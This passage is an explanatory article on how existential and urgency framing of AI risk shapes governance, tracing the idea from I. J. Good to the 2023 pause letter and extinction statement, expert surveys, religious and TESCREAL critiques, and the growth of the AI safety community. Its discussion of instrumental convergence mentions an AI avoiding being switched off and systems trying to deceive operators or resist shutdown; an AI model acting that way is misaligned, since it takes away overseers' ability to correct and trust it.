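# Existential and urgency framing in AI safety, and what it does to governance

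## What is existential and urgency framing?

Existential framing means describing artificial intelligence (AI) chiefly as a matter of human survival, and urgency framing means describing it as a problem with a short deadline, after which action is too late. Both began among a few mathematicians, science-fiction writers and philosophers, and later spread to the heads of the largest AI companies and, from 2023, to governments. Scholars of politics and technology study this language because it may affect which AI harms governments regulate first, what tools they use, how fast they move and whose advice they take. Some of these scholars think it has made policy worse, while its defenders think it describes a real danger that officials would otherwise ignore.

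Framing means presenting an issue so that some features stand out and some responses seem natural. The term is neutral, because describing anything, including AI, requires choosing what to emphasize. An alarming frame can be accurate, though any frame can mislead even when every statement in it is true.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This includes a future in which people survive but never again govern themselves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A timeline is a forecast of when one of these, or some other named capability, will arrive, and it depends heavily on how demanding the forecaster's definition is. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025),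 a study of the assumptions behind such forecasts, requires only that AGI match or surpass human intelligence "across a range of different tasks". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, uses a much stricter definition, under which an AGI must outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet the first definition many years before the second, which is one reason researchers still dispute what AGI means.

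P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimated probability of AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may refer to extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general, and that individual estimates range from effectively zero to 99.9%, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It may also be unclear whether an estimate assumes that AGI will be built. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of ever arriving, puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it does, and sees no danger otherwise. They could honestly quote either 10% or their overall estimate of 5% (0.5 × 0.1).

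### Stakes, deadline and threshold

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that millions of people read. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Coxon on Anthropic and its rival OpenAI: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The sentence combines a claim about stakes ("our lives"), a claim about time ("racing straight") and a claim that one threshold matters above all others ("self-improving superintelligence"). Other speakers would name artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the threshold. The three claims often appear together, but a person can accept any of them and reject the rest.

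Expert forecasts can combine high stakes with a long deadline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert expected AGI, if it comes this century, in 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it takes until after 2065. A few weeks later, the institute asked about the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert estimate of 2% even if AI progress through 2030 is slow and leaves AI a capable assistant to human workers. Killing 10% of humanity falls far short of extinction, but few governments would ignore a 2% chance of it, even without a deadline next year.

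High stakes do not require a threshold either. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between "decisive" and "accumulative" existential risk. An accumulative risk can build up without a single moment when a machine surpasses its makers.

Urgency without talk of extinction is also easy to find. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories warn that capabilities may soon exceed anyone's ability to understand or control them. The text is strongly urgent and names a threshold, the automation of AI research, but mentions neither extinction nor AGI.

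The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts a threshold but not doom. For decades he has forecast a "Singularity" in the mid-2040s, when human and machine intelligence will merge, and he welcomes it as humanity's destiny.

Keeping the claims separate also makes it clearer which one a piece of evidence or a criticism affects. Evidence that AI is improving quickly bears on the deadline, but it is only weak evidence about whether advanced AI would kill anyone. For the same reason, a critic who shows that AGI is a muddled concept has not shown that the danger is any smaller.

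### One fact under three descriptions

The Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song wrote in a comment attached to *Pacing the Frontier* that tests called CyberGym and ExploitGym show AI agents finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in real programs.

A consumer lawyer might call this a product fault. The company is selling a tool that foreseeably helps burglars, and the natural remedies are testing before release, liability for damage and withdrawal of the faulty version. An intelligence officer would more likely call it a security threat and focus on access, keeping the model from adversaries, giving defenders a head start and restricting what anyone may publish. Export controls are one such response. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models closed to all foreign nationals. A researcher who expects superintelligence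 would see the model as a step towards it and a sign of how much machines can do unaided, and would want to slow the training of the next model or negotiate a treaty.

All of these descriptions can be true of the same model at the same time. Song uses two of them in one comment, warning of "cyberattacks at scale" in support of a statement about the pace of AI development as a whole. But the first description makes the model a matter for a product regulator and the courts, the second for a security agency that works largely in secret, and the third for heads of government.

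### From Good to the statements of 2023

The idea of a decisive threshold is older than the AI industry. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a critique of the idea, traces it back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Good reasoned that since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

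Fisher and Severini credit Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, with the first published assertion, in 1983, that a technological singularity was inevitable. Vinge could not describe the process that would bring it about and thought the process "not important". In a paper for NASA ten years later, he named three mechanisms: constantly accelerating technology, Good's intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. He argued that people would stop at nothing to be first because the gains would be so large.

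Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made human survival the central concern. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described how a superintelligent agent might emerge, behave and threaten humanity, and the book greatly influenced elite opinion. In 2009 he had been careful to say that such a future depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible at all. Fisher and Severini think some of Vinge's sense of inevitability returned in the book.

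Most academic AI researchers avoided this framing. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), one of them recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California where the academics disliked speculation about the far future. Their field had been through "AI winters", periods when it had a bad reputation for overpromising, and they had learned to prefer rigorous results in the present.

Two public statements spread this language beyond the circle in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asks whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and it describes the laboratories as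 locked in an "out-of-control race". It also quotes OpenAI's remark that "at some point" outside review and limits on growth might become important, and replies, "That point is now." Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI, had also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the demand was narrow and left alone most AI research and every product already on the market.

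The second statement, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May, is a single sentence. It ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war and asks the world to make reducing it "a global priority". The center's *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as opening up discussion of a worry people had found hard to voice, and making it common knowledge that many experts shared it. Over 300 people had signed on the day of release, according to Fortune (2023). The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Bengio and his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign.

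The pause letter has a deadline and a policy, but the extinction statement has neither and does not mention AGI. It is almost entirely about the stakes, which may be why people who were competing to build the technology could sign it.

Officials quickly took up the statement. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed new steps towards global AI governance and justified them with warnings from "scientists and experts". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, add that the president of the European Commission echoed the statement in a speech that September, and that the Center for AI Safety later helped draft a Californian bill on catastrophic harms.

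### What AI researchers believed

Experts did not agree, though Guterres spoke as if they did. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean three times the median implies that a minority gave very high estimates and a large group gave low ones.

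Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, had refused to take part in the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that it had used four wordings and got a median of 5% on three of them and 10% on the fourth. These results rule out the suspicion that one loaded phrase produced the figure, but they don't fully answer Dietterich's objection, since all four wordings were about extinction or something close to it. The result also depends on who answers. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard put a slightly altered version of the question to their audience, the mean answer before the event was 50.5%.

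For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. They collected responses in June and July 2024 and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, or keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Of all respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

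The results of these two surveys are compatible, although both sides of the framing debate like to quote one against the other. A researcher may put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The first survey measured probability, while the second measured something closer to salience, meaning how high people rank an issue among those that matter to them. Fewer than 8% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed the survey, so neither the calm nor the alarmed majority should be taken to represent the field.

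The answers from 2024 are also old by the standards of this technology. After a safety meeting in October 2026, the academic who remembered Asilomar observed that it had become very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI will remain unable to do for long. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a considerable shift from the caution of 2017. Still, people can support such a policy because they fear for jobs or elections as well as for the species.

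### What distortion would mean

Critics say that existential and urgency framing distorts governance. A distortion can usefully be defined as a decision that is worse than the one the available evidence supports because of how the issue was framed. Anyone alleging a distortion would therefore have to show what decision the evidence supported and that the framing led to a worse one.

The baseline is the decision a well-informed government would have made on the same evidence. The government's earlier policy is the wrong baseline, because a change of policy may be an improvement. To show that the framing caused a decision, we need evidence that the government would have decided differently if the risk had been described another way. Guterres cited the 2023 warnings as a reason to act, which is better evidence than most, but ChatGPT had just brought AI to worldwide attention, and the UN might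 well have acted anyway.

There are several kinds of evidence for the link between framing and governance, and writers often move from one to another without noting the difference. Bareis and colleagues studied texts, which can show what authors assume and exaggerate. Hoes and Gilardi ran experiments that measured what people thought after reading headlines. Neither method shows what governments then did, such as how a ministry spent its budget.

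A frame could distort governance by four routes.

- **Attention.** Officials have limited time and money, and may spend them on speculative dangers while neglecting present harms, those that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fraud. This is the distraction hypothesis.
- **Choice of instrument.** A government that thinks about survival may pick a moratorium, secrecy or an export ban where liability law or routine inspection would have worked better.
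- **Pace.** A short deadline may push lawmakers to act before they understand the problem, or to skip consultation. It may equally rescue them from acting too late.
- **Who decides.** If the danger is technical and extreme, politicians may defer to the few people who claim to understand it, many of whom work for the companies concerned. Fisher and Severini want a wider notion of expertise for this reason, since forecasts about AGI rest on beliefs about history and technological change as much as on computer science.

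Whether a frame distorts governments' priorities depends on how much attention the risk deserves. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, defended the extinction statement by recalling that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". If AI is a comparable danger, governments were neglecting it, and a frame that drew their attention to it corrected an error. Expert forecasts differ widely by scenario. With eight billion people alive, a catastrophe that kills a tenth of them means 800 million deaths. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly, which gives an expected toll of 16 million. If progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the estimate rises to 10% and the expected toll to 80 million. A budget that looks extravagant on the first figure may look too small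 on the second. Bareis and colleagues would reject this calculation, because they hold that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, only assessed for plausibility. But that position also involves a judgement about the risk, and therefore about how much attention it deserves.

Whether this framing distorts governance depends partly on how large the danger is, but parts of that judgment can be made without knowing. A leader who tells the public that a divided profession is unanimous has misinformed them whatever the odds of extinction, and a six-month pause that left the underlying problem untouched would be a poor policy whether p(doom) was 1% or 50%.

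## Is belief in an AI apocalypse a form of religion?

Some critics think that warnings of extinction from AI belong to the history of religion and that governments should therefore discount them. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares forecasts of AI catastrophe with Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end and concludes that the similarity makes the warnings "of less concern in the making of policy". If that inference is sound, it nearly settles the dispute over whether the warnings distort governance, because any time a government spends on a revived myth is wasted.

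The usual comparison is with millenarianism, the expectation that an imminent, total change will end the present order. The Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences in Berkeley quotes the theologian William Grassie, who calls the movement around the Singularity "a kind of secular religion".

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

The comparison with religion is older than today's fear of AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing with popular science books on robotics and AI. These included *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1998) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999).

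Geraci found that ancient apocalyptic writing and the work of Moravec and Kurzweil share a feeling of alienation within the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. Ancient believers expected God to end history and raise the dead. Moravec and Kurzweil, frustrated by the limits of bodily life, expected people to upload their minds into machines and live in a virtual paradise. Without God to bring this about, they relied on evolution, which in their account guarantees that the machines will come. Geraci later went further, writing in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement* that the salvation promised by science and technology "has its roots in Christian theology".

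The books Geraci discussed in 2008 were hopeful, and he was explaining why some engineers looked forward to intelligent machines. People who cite him against extinction warnings are applying his findings to writers he was not writing about. The comparison with religion may still hold for those writers, but it needs its own evidence.

### Five points of comparison

A millenarian story begins with a corrupt present. Thelot finds the equivalent in complaints about mortal bodies and limited minds. This fits Moravec and Kurzweil well, but it fits people who fear extinction much less well, because most of them want to keep the world they have. Few millenarians have campaigned to delay the millennium, whereas David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who expects superhuman AI to kill everybody, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that "we should stop immediately".

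The imminent break is a closer match. In MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* (October 2025), Heaven quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying of AGI that "there will be a before and an after". Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, says in the same article that people imagine its arrival "as an event". Believers in an intelligence explosion expect an imminent break, but those who expect an accumulative catastrophe do not, and neither does the median expert, who puts AGI in 2050.

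Thelot proposes superintelligence as the transcendent power, casting it as an Antichrist that deceives people by imitating goodness. The likeness is real, but a superintelligence, unlike a god or devil, would exist only if people built it. They could decide not to, which is why the warnings lead to proposals for treaties and pauses.

Then humanity is either saved or destroyed. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), summarises the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most influential of the early AI pessimists. In this view, a sufficiently intelligent machine would by default exterminate humanity in pursuit of its own goals, but would create a permanent utopia if researchers aligned those goals exactly with human ones at the first attempt. Thelot notes that salvation here depends on a few technologists, and asks who would be among the saved. Landau-Taylor points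 out that Christian millenarians expected the world to be remade, while technological pessimists mostly expect it to end, a difference that Thelot's scheme tends to obscure.

The last point is a group that knows in advance what is coming. Heaven's example is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 165-page manifesto *Situational Awareness* (2024) divides people, in Heaven's reading, into those who see what is coming and those who do not. When Heaven talked to researchers who took AGI for granted, he felt that they knew something he didn't, but none of them could tell him what it was. The signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, by contrast, wanted everyone to know what they believed. Religious movements can also be eager to spread their beliefs, so this openness does not undermine the comparison, but it does make the believers' reasons easier to inspect.

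### A conference and a forum

An anthropologist who studied two groups found hope in one and despair in the other. The hopeful group was a philosophical society that held a two-day conference at an old British university in March 2016. Fifty to sixty people came, most of them young white men studying philosophy or the sciences. The society wanted to find one rule that could guide every other ethical decision. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and a speaker from a transhumanist organisation called for "phasing out suffering", partly by altering people so that they would be happier from birth. Members of the audience brought up *Brave New World*. The discussion then moved on to a posthuman species that would leave Earth behind and live among the stars.

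The anthropologist told a group of newcomers and their guide that the society's search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk about God. They strongly denied it. Their denial is weak evidence against the comparison, since people can inherit religious habits of thought without noticing. But if no denial can count against the comparison, it is hard to test.

The despairing case came from LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded to refine "the art of human rationality". In its 2016 survey, 84.2% of those who answered the question held no religious views. In 2010, a member called Roko had argued there that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare would have reason to punish anyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. It might torment simulated copies of them for ever. By this argument, reading the post put the reader in danger.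 Yudkowsky banned the subject and said that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Several members noticed the resemblance to religion themselves, mentioning Sunday school and Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of eternal reward or punishment justifies belief in God.

Both groups moved from anxiety to a call for action. The conference speaker told young academics that writing journal articles was not enough, and critics alleged that Roko's post was a device for raising research money. These observations show religious patterns among people who reject religion. But sixty conference-goers and one notorious thread are not a sample of AI safety researchers, and the forum's founder hoped that Roko's argument was false.

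### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, trace the origins of the pursuit of AGI rather than likening it to a religion. In a 2024 paper, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they ask why AGI became a dominant goal in AI and argue that the values behind it come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven ideologies:

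- transhumanism;
- Extropianism, an optimistic and largely libertarian transhumanism of the 1990s;
- singularitarianism, which expects the Singularity and wants to steer it;
- cosmism, which hopes that intelligence will spread through the universe;
- rationalism, in the sense of the LessWrong community;
- effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

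In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism "the backbone of the TESCREAL bundle" and describes the next three ideologies in the acronym as variations of it.

The evidence of descent includes both ideas and people. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Both eugenicists and transhumanists wanted to improve the human species, though most modern transhumanists would leave the choice to individuals. Nick Bostrom, whose book made superintelligence a respectable topic, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and later LessWrong. Gebru and Torres also argue that discriminatory attitudes were passed down with the ideas, and that talk of "safety" and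 "benefiting humanity" helps AGI companies avoid accountability.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label tells us anything. It groups people who want opposite things. Kurzweil welcomes the Singularity, while Yudkowsky wants an international ban on the research that might bring it about, so the label does not tell a minister which policy someone will recommend. Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper, adds that many people working on AI do not realize how close they are to these ideologies.

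The thesis is more convincing about the origins of the AGI companies than about everyone who now fears AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio became alarmed after long careers in deep learning, and Huxley's membership of a eugenics society does little to explain their alarm.

### AGI as a conspiracy theory

Heaven proposed a different comparison, calling AGI "a lot like a conspiracy theory". On his account, a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive disappointment, a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of rescue from the horrors of this world. He thinks AGI has nearly all of these. The idea of AGI also spread like a conspiracy theory, from a fringe to people in power. When the AI researcher Ben Goertzel needed a book title in the 2000s, his former employee Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg later co-founded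 DeepMind, and he remembers "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences" in the early days.

Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, gave Heaven an extreme example of how flexible a belief can be. He had studied an Arizona community called People Unlimited, whose members believed they were immortal. When some of them died, the others concluded that the dead must have done something wrong. Heaven sees a milder version in the response to OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed many enthusiasts in the summer of 2025. They still expected AGI, but at a later date.

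That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reasonable forecaster who saw slower progress than expected would also have moved the date back. The behaviour is suspicious only if disappointments never lower the forecaster's confidence that AGI will come at all, or if the same person shortens the forecast after every good result and ignores the bad ones. *Heaven* documents neither pattern in any individual.

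A conspiracy theory also normally involves conspirators. Heaven concedes that the analogy is not perfect and that believers in AGI accuse no secret group of holding it back. *Intelligence artificielle générale* (Guillaud, 2025) relayed Heaven's argument to French readers under a much harsher headline, which called AGI the tech industry's "délire complotiste", or conspiracist delusion. When Heaven suggested to Krueger that AGI was an article of faith, Krueger replied that this was "completely backwards" and that the real article of faith was the belief that AGI would not come.

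### What a likeness can prove

Scholars and critics who call the belief religious make at least three separate claims: that it resembles a religious story, that it descends from one, and that it gives its holders purpose, company and hope, as religion does. All three claims could be true even if the belief is correct.

A prediction can follow the pattern of a religious apocalypse and still be true. Thelot's scheme includes a secular apocalypse with a warning, an ordeal and a rescue, in which scientists divert an asteroid at the last second. If astronomers announced tomorrow that an asteroid was on its way, the announcement would fit this pattern, and the sensible response would be to check the orbit. An idea's religious origins don't show whether it is true either. Johannes Kepler searched the heavens for God's design, and his laws of planetary motion are still in use. A belief can also serve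 a social function without being false. The campaign against nuclear weapons was a response to real warheads, even though it also gave people friends and a purpose in life.

The origins of a belief matter when the only evidence for it is that people hold it. Suppose that frightening prophecies would appear with 90% probability if AI were dangerous and with 80% probability if it were not, because every generation produces them. Someone who initially put the danger at 5% should then raise that estimate to only about 5.6% on hearing such a prophecy (0.045 ÷ 0.805). The history of apocalyptic belief is therefore a good reason to give little weight to the mere existence of alarm, but not to ignore an argument or experiment that anyone can examine.

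Believers in AI catastrophe offer arguments. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would achieve it better by acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off, so it could become dangerous without being hostile to people. Critics can dispute the steps of such arguments, as Heaven does when he denies that intelligence is a quantity engineers can keep increasing. Whether his objection is sound doesn't depend on how much belief in AI catastrophe resembles religion.

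The defenders also reply that many believers are distinguished scientists, including Hinton and Bengio. This makes it hard to dismiss the belief as the product of a sect, but eminent people have raised false alarms before. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), for example, predicted mass starvation in the 1970s.

Track records are a fairer test than resemblance to religion or the eminence of believers. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all correctly projected warming, and ten came close to the rate that followed. AI's record is poorer. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, notes that AI researchers have tended towards bold predictions since the field's early days, and blames vague theory as well as opportunism. A British review in 1973 found "a pronounced feeling of disappointment" among people who had entered the field with high hopes. Japan's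 Fifth Generation project, on which the government spent $850 million, ended quietly in 1992. These hopes were too optimistic about progress, which is a reason to doubt predicted dates for powerful AI but little evidence of how dangerous it would be.

### When the date passes

Some predictions about AI, such as that it will pass a particular test by a particular year, are as easy to check as a weather forecast, and everyone can see if they fail. The March 2016 conference took place during the match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and one speaker was pleased to have won a bet with another academic about when a machine would do so.

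Predictions of AGI are harder to check because people can disagree about whether it has arrived. Definitions of it are "all over the map", as Lindsay (2025) writes in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. According to *The AGI Inquisition* (Monroe, 2026), the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI said in September 2026 that the release of GPT-6 Astra had opened the age of AGI. Monroe, a critic of the industry, regards AGI as a marketing term. Even if the two sides agreed on everything the model does, they could still disagree about whether the prophecy had come true.

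Predictions of extinction are the hardest to judge by their track record, because no one would be left to record one that came true. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 failed dates for the end of the world, but such a list would contain only failures whether the danger had been small or large. The list does show that people often name dates without good grounds. Anyone who wants to test the fear of AI has to look at what it implies will happen before any catastrophe, for instance that systems too weak to do much harm will already try to deceive their operators or resist being switched off.

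The best-known study of failed prophecy concerns Dorothy Martin, an American who expected a great flood in December 1954 and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Leon Festinger and two colleagues, whose observers had secretly joined the group, reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that the failure made members more committed and more eager to find converts. But Thomas Kelly, who studied newly opened archives for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), found that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and recruiting stopped. Critics of AI forecasts often assume that believers behave as Festinger and his colleagues reported.

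Other movements reinterpreted the prediction. The Millerites, American Protestants who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, broke up when he did not. Some abandoned the belief, but others decided that the date had been right and the event had taken place in heaven. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to announce that AGI has arrived while daily life goes on much as before, which is easy with a loose definition of AGI.

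Landau-Taylor looks at fears of poison gas, nuclear fallout, overpopulation and pollution since the First World War. He estimates that people give an apocalypse twenty or thirty years to arrive and then drift away without anyone admitting a mistake. He bases this on chosen examples, not a count. An unfulfilled warning is not always a false one, because people sometimes prevent the harm by acting on the warning. As his essay notes, rivers and city air became cleaner partly because most wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s.

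AI forecasts have not simply failed, either. In October 2025 Heaven wrote that the case for AGI rested on the premise that AI would keep getting better, and asked what would happen if it didn't. It improved so much that a year later researchers hesitated to name a task it would not soon manage. People Unlimited never had evidence of that kind. Rapid progress makes short timelines more credible and the charge of blind faith in AGI less credible, but it doesn't show whether the resulting machines would kill anyone.

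### What the comparison explains

The religious comparison is more useful for understanding how people hold the belief than for deciding whether it is true. For example, some accounts of coming to fear AI resemble conversion stories, in which a life is divided into before and after. Nielsen (2024), in an essay on superintelligence that "emerged from a personal crisis", recalls working largely on AI from 2011 to 2015 and then coming to doubt that this was wise. Sutskever spent years building the foundations of a technology that now frightens him, then left OpenAI to found a company devoted to making it safe. But anyone who came to suspect that their work might kill people would probably go through something similar, whether or not they had a religious background.

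The comparison with religion also helps explain the moral intensity. Many effective altruists pledge at least a tenth of their income for life, much like a tithe, though the money goes to many causes besides AI. At the extreme, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue for enforcing an international ban on advanced AI even at the risk of nuclear retaliation. This reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in that a large enough loss can justify any sacrifice to avoid it, however unlikely the loss is. The resemblance is weaker if the probability is really 5% or 10%, since people routinely insure against smaller risks. The estimated probability therefore matters a great deal for governments, and the stakes alone should not be enough to persuade them.

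The comparison with religion is perhaps most helpful for understanding why salvation and doom are paired. A Lawfare review of a book by the science writer Adam Becker describes a loosely shared vision in which humanity either uses AI to turn stars and galaxies into resources or becomes a resource itself. Both outcomes follow from the assumption that intelligence confers almost unlimited power, so the same person can present both as possible without contradiction. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have promised abundance, voyages to the stars and a "country of geniuses", and all three signed the extinction statement. Someone who rejects the assumption has reason to doubt the paradise as much as the catastrophe, and to expect a technology with large but limited benefits and harms, which governments have some experience of regulating.

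## How did a research community come to share these beliefs?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field grew up largely outside universities, and reports that many prominent researchers credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, including a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the politics of AI, and four colleagues examined the field's growth in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety", published in the journal First Monday in 2024. An epistemic culture is the set of practices a community uses to decide what counts as knowledge. Field-building is the community's own term. *Building the field of AI safety*, a page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, applies it to anything aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community.

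As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed noticed a small, close-knit group at AI events whose members worried about the far future. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding people like them through the FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed's team began its study with the fund's list of grants. Some grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off from teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that these professors thought of the money as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. The fund dissolved when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept growing, so one donor's fortune cannot explain its success.

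After the grants, the team examined four kinds of activity: online community-building (careers advice and web forums), forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community. Their method was qualitative, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes the study as an ethnography. Such a method can trace how a belief spreads, but it is less good at distinguishing people whom a community persuades from those who join because they already agree.

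### Careers advice and forums

The typical recruit in the study is a computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety research on forums.

Careers advice often comes from 80,000 Hours, which judges problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how this test favoured existential risk. Importance depends on whose lives count. If a trillion people might yet be born and each counts as much as anyone alive, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation (10¹² × 10⁻⁶), which few other causes can match. Neglectedness depends on what counts as working on the problem. Plenty of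 researchers were studying bias and privacy, but hardly anyone was studying extinction, so extinction scored highly on neglectedness.

The student therefore sees a ranking of problems before knowing much about any of them. The EA Forum's *AI safety* page reports that 80,000 Hours rates technical safety research a "priority path", among the most promising careers it has found. The 80,000 Hours job board has sent people to OpenAI and Anthropic, and also to Microsoft and the British government. Ahmed objects that AI safety now attracts so much money that it is no longer neglected. The community gives neglected problems a higher score, so this should lower the score for AI safety, though a defender could answer that spending on safety is still tiny compared with spending on making AI more capable.

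Recruits also read many of the same books, including *Superintelligence* and two by Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. This shared background helps them argue quickly on forums, where they can build on each other's ideas without waiting for peer review. Anyone can try posting on LessWrong, but the AI Alignment Forum admits only authors who have won "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. This keeps the discussion expert and polite, but it also lets existing members decide which newcomers are worth hearing. Researchers who think extinction is a silly topic have little reason to seek their approval.

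Belonging matters too. People wearing effective altruist merchandise told Ahmed that they did not agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

### Forecasts, papers and prizes

Forecasting turns an argument about the future into a number that other people can cite. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) identified forecasting as a common feature of AI safety research. The EA Forum's page on AI safety, for example, cites a survey of about 700 machine learning researchers to answer the objection that work on AI risk rests on a Pascal's wager. The researchers' median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5%, and 48% of them gave at least 10%. The page concludes that these probabilities are at least 100,000 times too high for the objection to apply.

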